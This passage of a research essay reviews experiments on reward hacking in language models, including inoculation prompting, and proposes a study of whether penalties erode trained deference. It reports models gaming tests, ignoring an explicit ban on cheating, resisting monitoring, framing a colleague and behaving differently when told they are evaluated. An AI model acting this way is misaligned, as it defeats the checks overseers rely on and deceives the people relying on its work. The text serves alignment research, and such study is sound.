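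By the end of training, the models cheated almost every time. Their scores ranged from 0.25 to 0.36 across the five runs, clearly higher than before training. The score did not rise in runs where a model never learned to cheat. This makes it unlikely that the models lost their deference through disuse while practising programming, because disuse should have affected the honest runs too.

Of the ten measures, the one about the detection system comes closest to measuring trained deference, because it concerns whether a model accepts oversight. Some of the auditor's scenarios were also about shutdown, but the average combines them with scenarios about drugs, fraud and many other subjects. A higher score therefore means that a model behaved worse, but it doesn't measure how much of the change was a loss of deference.

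*School of Reward Hacks* (Taylor and colleagues, 2025), often cited alongside these experiments, trained models by imitation rather than outcome reward. The models learned from conversations in which an assistant cheats on small tasks, many of them unrelated to computers. According to Yudelson and Ivanov's summary, the cheating carried over to new and more serious tasks, and some but not all of the models also became misaligned in other ways. So a model can learn wider misconduct from examples of cheating, without being rewarded for it.

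### Models told not to cheat

A better test of deference is to tell a model not to cheat and then reward it for cheating. Golechha, Black and Bloom (2026), in *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL*, did this at the UK AI Security Institute with four open models from the Olmo 3 and GPT-OSS families. The prompt described ways to cheat and included an instruction not to use them. Passing the tests earned 4 points, laying out the reasoning in the right format earned 1, and breaking the instruction carried no penalty.

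All four models learned to cheat anyway, under most settings of the penalty for moving away from the earlier version of the model. This is direct evidence that outcome reward can override an explicit instruction, but a price effect is enough to explain it, since the models were rewarded for cheating and not for obeying.

Wider misconduct was much less consistent. Golechha and colleagues compared the models with others that had the same training but with the loopholes closed. Most of the models that cheated were less accepting of the monitoring system and more likely to frame a colleague. The larger Olmo model framed the colleague in 27 percent of trials in one run, but the largest GPT-OSS model showed hardly any increase.

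Results also varied between repetitions. In a version that used documents to teach the ways to cheat, two copies of the smaller Olmo model, trained identically apart from random variation, framed the colleague in 65 percent and 39 percent of trials. The comparison model, which had no chance to cheat, also became slightly more prone to misconduct, so some of the increase may have come from the training in general.

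Yudelson and Ivanov found almost no wider misconduct. They trained GPT-OSS 120B and Kimi K2.5 on varied coding tasks without telling either model how to cheat. Both discovered ways to do it and also tried them more often on new tasks. But their scores on Anthropic's six evaluations stayed close to zero, except that Kimi occasionally failed the monitoring scenario, which it had also failed before training. Conversations with an automated auditor showed no significant change in GPT-OSS.

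The researchers also tried to make the models more misaligned by adding a prompt, partway through training, that forbade reward hacking in the strongest terms and called it a sign of a misaligned model. Cheating fell briefly, then rose again. In the transcripts, the models ignored the ban rather than arguing with it. After about 50 more steps of training under the ban, the models were no more misaligned on other tests.

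In this case, reward made the models less obedient to one instruction but apparently left their other limits intact, as the direct trade-off predicts. If breaking the ban had taught them that rules in general need not be followed, their behaviour elsewhere should have become worse.

The null result has limits. The models had already learned to cheat before the ban, so the experiment tested whether a new instruction could stop a habit, not whether a firmly trained instruction would survive. Yudelson and Ivanov also think their training may have been too weak or too narrow. The same two models did become broadly misaligned when the researchers trained them on examples of insecure code.

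A commenter on their post reports that several unpublished attempts to produce emergent misalignment by rewarding cheating failed, and that few people know about them. If so, the published experiments exaggerate how often rewarding cheating has this effect, just as selective publication can exaggerate the effect of rewards on people.

| Experiment | Models | What the prompt said about cheating | Learned to cheat | Wider misconduct |
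|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jose and Stastny | Llama 3.3 70B | How to do it | Yes | Clear increase |
| Jose and Stastny | Llama 3.3 70B | How to do it, and that it was acceptable | Yes | About the same as in models that never cheated |
| Golechha and colleagues | Olmo 3 and GPT-OSS | How to do it, and not to | Yes, in most runs | Increase in some models |
| Yudelson and Ivanov | GPT-OSS 120B and Kimi K2.5 | Nothing at first, then a strict ban | Yes | Almost none |

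The experiments differ in their models, tasks and training methods, so the table can't show which difference mattered. Results may also vary partly because a second language model judges whether each answer is misaligned. Golechha and colleagues found that the original judges sometimes counted open models' gibberish or confusion as misconduct, and replaced them with a stricter judge.

Developers reported in 2026 that some of their agents, when used outside the laboratory, had done things they were not authorised to do, but these observations do not show why.

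### The same reward with permission

Inoculation prompting comes closest to testing how a reward's meaning affects a model. Two models receive the same reward for the same cheating, but the prompt for one describes cheating as acceptable in this case. If only the reward mattered, training should affect both models in the same way.

In Jose and Stastny's experiment, models given permission to cheat did so, as the others did, but their misalignment scores were very similar to those of models that had never learned to cheat. Anthropic's researchers had found the same, and permission was the most reliable of the remedies they tried for preventing wider misconduct.

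This fits the earlier suggestion that reward alone does not determine which motivations training strengthens, since a model that cheats with permission does not necessarily learn to disregard its developers' wishes.

This finding is compatible with the norm view of Haifa, though the two seem opposed. The norm view is that parents came late more often because they took the fine as permission, so it is about lateness itself. Golechha and colleagues' models likewise learned to cheat soonest when the prompt encouraged them to. Permission protected the models' behaviour in other situations, and the researchers in Haifa did not measure whether parents who paid for being late also became less considerate in other ways.

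Inoculation prompts have not worked in every experiment. Golechha and colleagues trained the smaller Olmo model six times, with a different prompt each time, and saw the most misconduct in the monitoring and framing scenarios when they used inoculation prompts. This could easily be chance, because they ran each prompt only once and repetitions elsewhere in their study differed widely. Still, the evidence that permission helps comes from fewer models than its fame suggests.

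### Permission in the prompt and permission as a belief

Jose and Stastny also tested whether they could teach a model that reward hacking is permitted. Before any reinforcement learning, they trained Llama on about 56,000 artificial articles and other documents that presented reward hacking as a useful way for developers to find and fix weaknesses. Afterwards the model spoke well of reward hacking, defended it in debate, and judged its own cheating more favourably.

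They then rewarded it for cheating as before, without saying in the prompt that this was acceptable. If what matters is whether the model treats cheating as permitted, the documents should have worked as well as the prompt. Instead, these models scored 0.37 to 0.55 across four runs, worse than all five models without the documents. If the documents had made no difference, the two groups would separate this completely by chance about once in 126 times.

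Part of the gap existed from the start because the documents themselves caused some misconduct, mostly in the monitoring scenario. But the models with documents still scored higher when the researchers left that scenario out. More documents might also have worked, since 200 million words and word fragments is very little compared with the text a model originally learns from.

In other cases, documents can shape what a model learns from later rewards. When Jose and Stastny wrote documents linking reward hackers with a preference for judging acts by their consequences, models that later learned to cheat gave more reasons based on consequences in answers about ethics. They suggest that creating a new association is easier than breaking an old one, and that ordinary text already links cheating with bad character.

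This result shows that self-reports can be misleading. A researcher who judged the model by its answers to questions about reward hacking would have expected it to be safe. In the experiments with people, too, participants' reported interest was a poor predictor of their behavior.

### Why inoculation might work

The effect may depend less on permission than the name "permission" implies. In *Inoculation Prompting*, Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025) trained GPT-4.1 to imitate three sets of examples that normally produce emergent misalignment: insecure code, reward hacking from *School of Reward Hacks*, and odd but harmless tastes in art and music. Adding the sentence "You are a malicious, evil assistant" to the training examples greatly reduced the misalignment in all three cases when the researchers then tested the models without it.

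Calling the model evil does not give it permission to do anything, so it should not have helped if inoculation worked by telling the model that it was breaking no rule. The content of the sentence still mattered. A similar prompt that mentioned writing code but not the flaws in the code had no benefit.

*Inoculation Prompting* (Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues, 2025) compared many prompts by training models on examples that taught both something useful and something unwanted, such as cheating on tests, flattering users or writing abusive replies. The more strongly a prompt brought out the unwanted behaviour before training, the better it usually worked as an inoculation, with correlations between 0.57 and 0.90 in four comparisons.

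The two-option calculation shows why this could happen. Each example of cheating raises the log-odds of cheating by α(1 − p), where p is the model's current probability of cheating. The increase is 0.99α when p is 1 percent, but only 0.1α when a prompt has already raised p to 90 percent. Training then changes the weights less, so less of the change carries over to other situations. Tan and colleagues give the same explanation in words, that inoculation makes the examples less surprising.

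They also describe the prompt as explaining away the bad intent in the examples. This resembles overjustification, since the prompt gives another reason for the cheating, which makes the cheating weaker evidence of bad character. The resemblance is loose because a smaller change in the weights could have the same result without any inference about character.

The explanation is less certain for reinforcement learning. Training has to move a model from rarely cheating to almost always cheating, and a prompt that makes it cheat more often from the start reduces the change needed. Raising the cheating rate from 1 to 99 percent increases the log-odds by 9.2, while raising it from 50 to 99 percent increases them by 4.6. But Jose and Stastny's documents also gave the model a head start, since it learned to cheat sooner, and its wider misconduct was worse. Either the size of the change doesn't determine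 how much wider misconduct results, or the documents did some other harm that outweighed the benefit of a smaller change.

Inoculation could also work by tying the behaviour to the prompt. *Countdown-Code* (2026) describes two Qwen models that cheated nearly always while a particular sentence was in the prompt during training, and almost never after the researchers removed it. The paper concludes that the behaviour was "prompt-conditioned rather than deeply internalized". On this account, the model has learned to cheat when it sees the sentence, not that cheating was acceptable on those occasions.

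Researchers could check this by putting the permission into test scenarios unrelated to coding. If the misconduct comes back, training had made it depend on the permission instead of preventing it. Tan and colleagues have some evidence of this kind, because later prompts could easily bring out the traits they had inoculated against.

Inoculation also depends on exact wording. Wichers and colleagues found that telling a model to "behave" as if a user's answer was correct reduced flattery much more than telling it to "respond" that way. Because one word matters so much, the technique is poor evidence that models respond to a rule's meaning. Early results also suggested that the protection may weaken with longer training. In two of the six models they tested, inoculation made the model more willing to misbehave when someone asked it to.

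### An experiment on penalties and deference

None of these experiments varies the size of a penalty, so they don't show whether a small fine would backfire on a model as it seems to have done in Haifa. In most of them, the researchers also did not train or measure the starting model's deference separately. A better experiment would first train deference, then add outcome reward, and then test the model in situations where breaking a limit gains it nothing.

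The coding assistant from the earlier calculation would suit this experiment. Researchers would first train an open model to ask before it changes a shared file, to stay within the folders it has permission to use, and to stop work when a person tells it to. After this training, the model should still proceed without permission about 10 percent of the time, so that outcome reward can strengthen that behavior. Researchers would then measure all three kinds of deference.

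Outcome training would then involve only the shared files. Proceeding would succeed 80 percent of the time and asking 60 percent, except in the control group. An overseer would catch half of all violations. The researchers would train separate copies of the model under seven conditions:

- a control in which asking and proceeding succeed equally often
- no penalty
- a small penalty of 0.2 that the prompt does not mention
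- the same small penalty, with a prompt that announces it
- a large penalty of 1 that the prompt does not mention
- the same large penalty, with a prompt that announces it
- no penalty, with a prompt that says it is fine to proceed

The small penalty averages 0.1 per violation, half of what the model gains by proceeding, so a price effect alone would make violations rise about half as fast as with no penalty. The large penalty averages 0.5, more than this gain, so violations should fall. A price effect could not explain violations rising faster with the small penalty than with no penalty.

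Announcing the penalty matters because explanations based on norms or information apply only if the model has been told about it. But the announcement could change behaviour immediately, simply because the model has read about fines. The researchers should therefore also show the model the announcement before outcome training begins, and subtract any effect it has then.

The main test, after training, would be whether the models respect the folder limits and obey orders to stop. Breaking these limits would bring no advantage, and training would not have rewarded it. The researchers should compare the models after the same number of steps and also at the point where each proceeds without permission half the time, because a model under a small penalty takes longer to learn to do so. If the models with a small penalty disobeyed orders to stop more often at that point than those with no penalty,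 that would be the closest result yet to crowding out. The slower models would have had more training by then, so each would need a control trained for the same number of steps.

The tests should look like ordinary work. Golechha and colleagues found that one of their misaligned models behaved better when the prompt said it was being evaluated, though they are not confident in the result. The researchers should also use full records of the model's actions to count violations, including violations the overseer missed.

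Each training run should count as one observation, because copies of the same model can turn out very differently. The spread across Jose and Stastny's runs suggests a standard deviation of up to 0.09 on their score. If rates of disobedience vary as much, 18 runs in each condition, or 126 in all, would give a 90 percent chance of detecting a difference of 10 percentage points between any two conditions. The experiment would also need to be repeated on at least one other family of models, because Olmo and GPT-OSS responded very differently to the same training.
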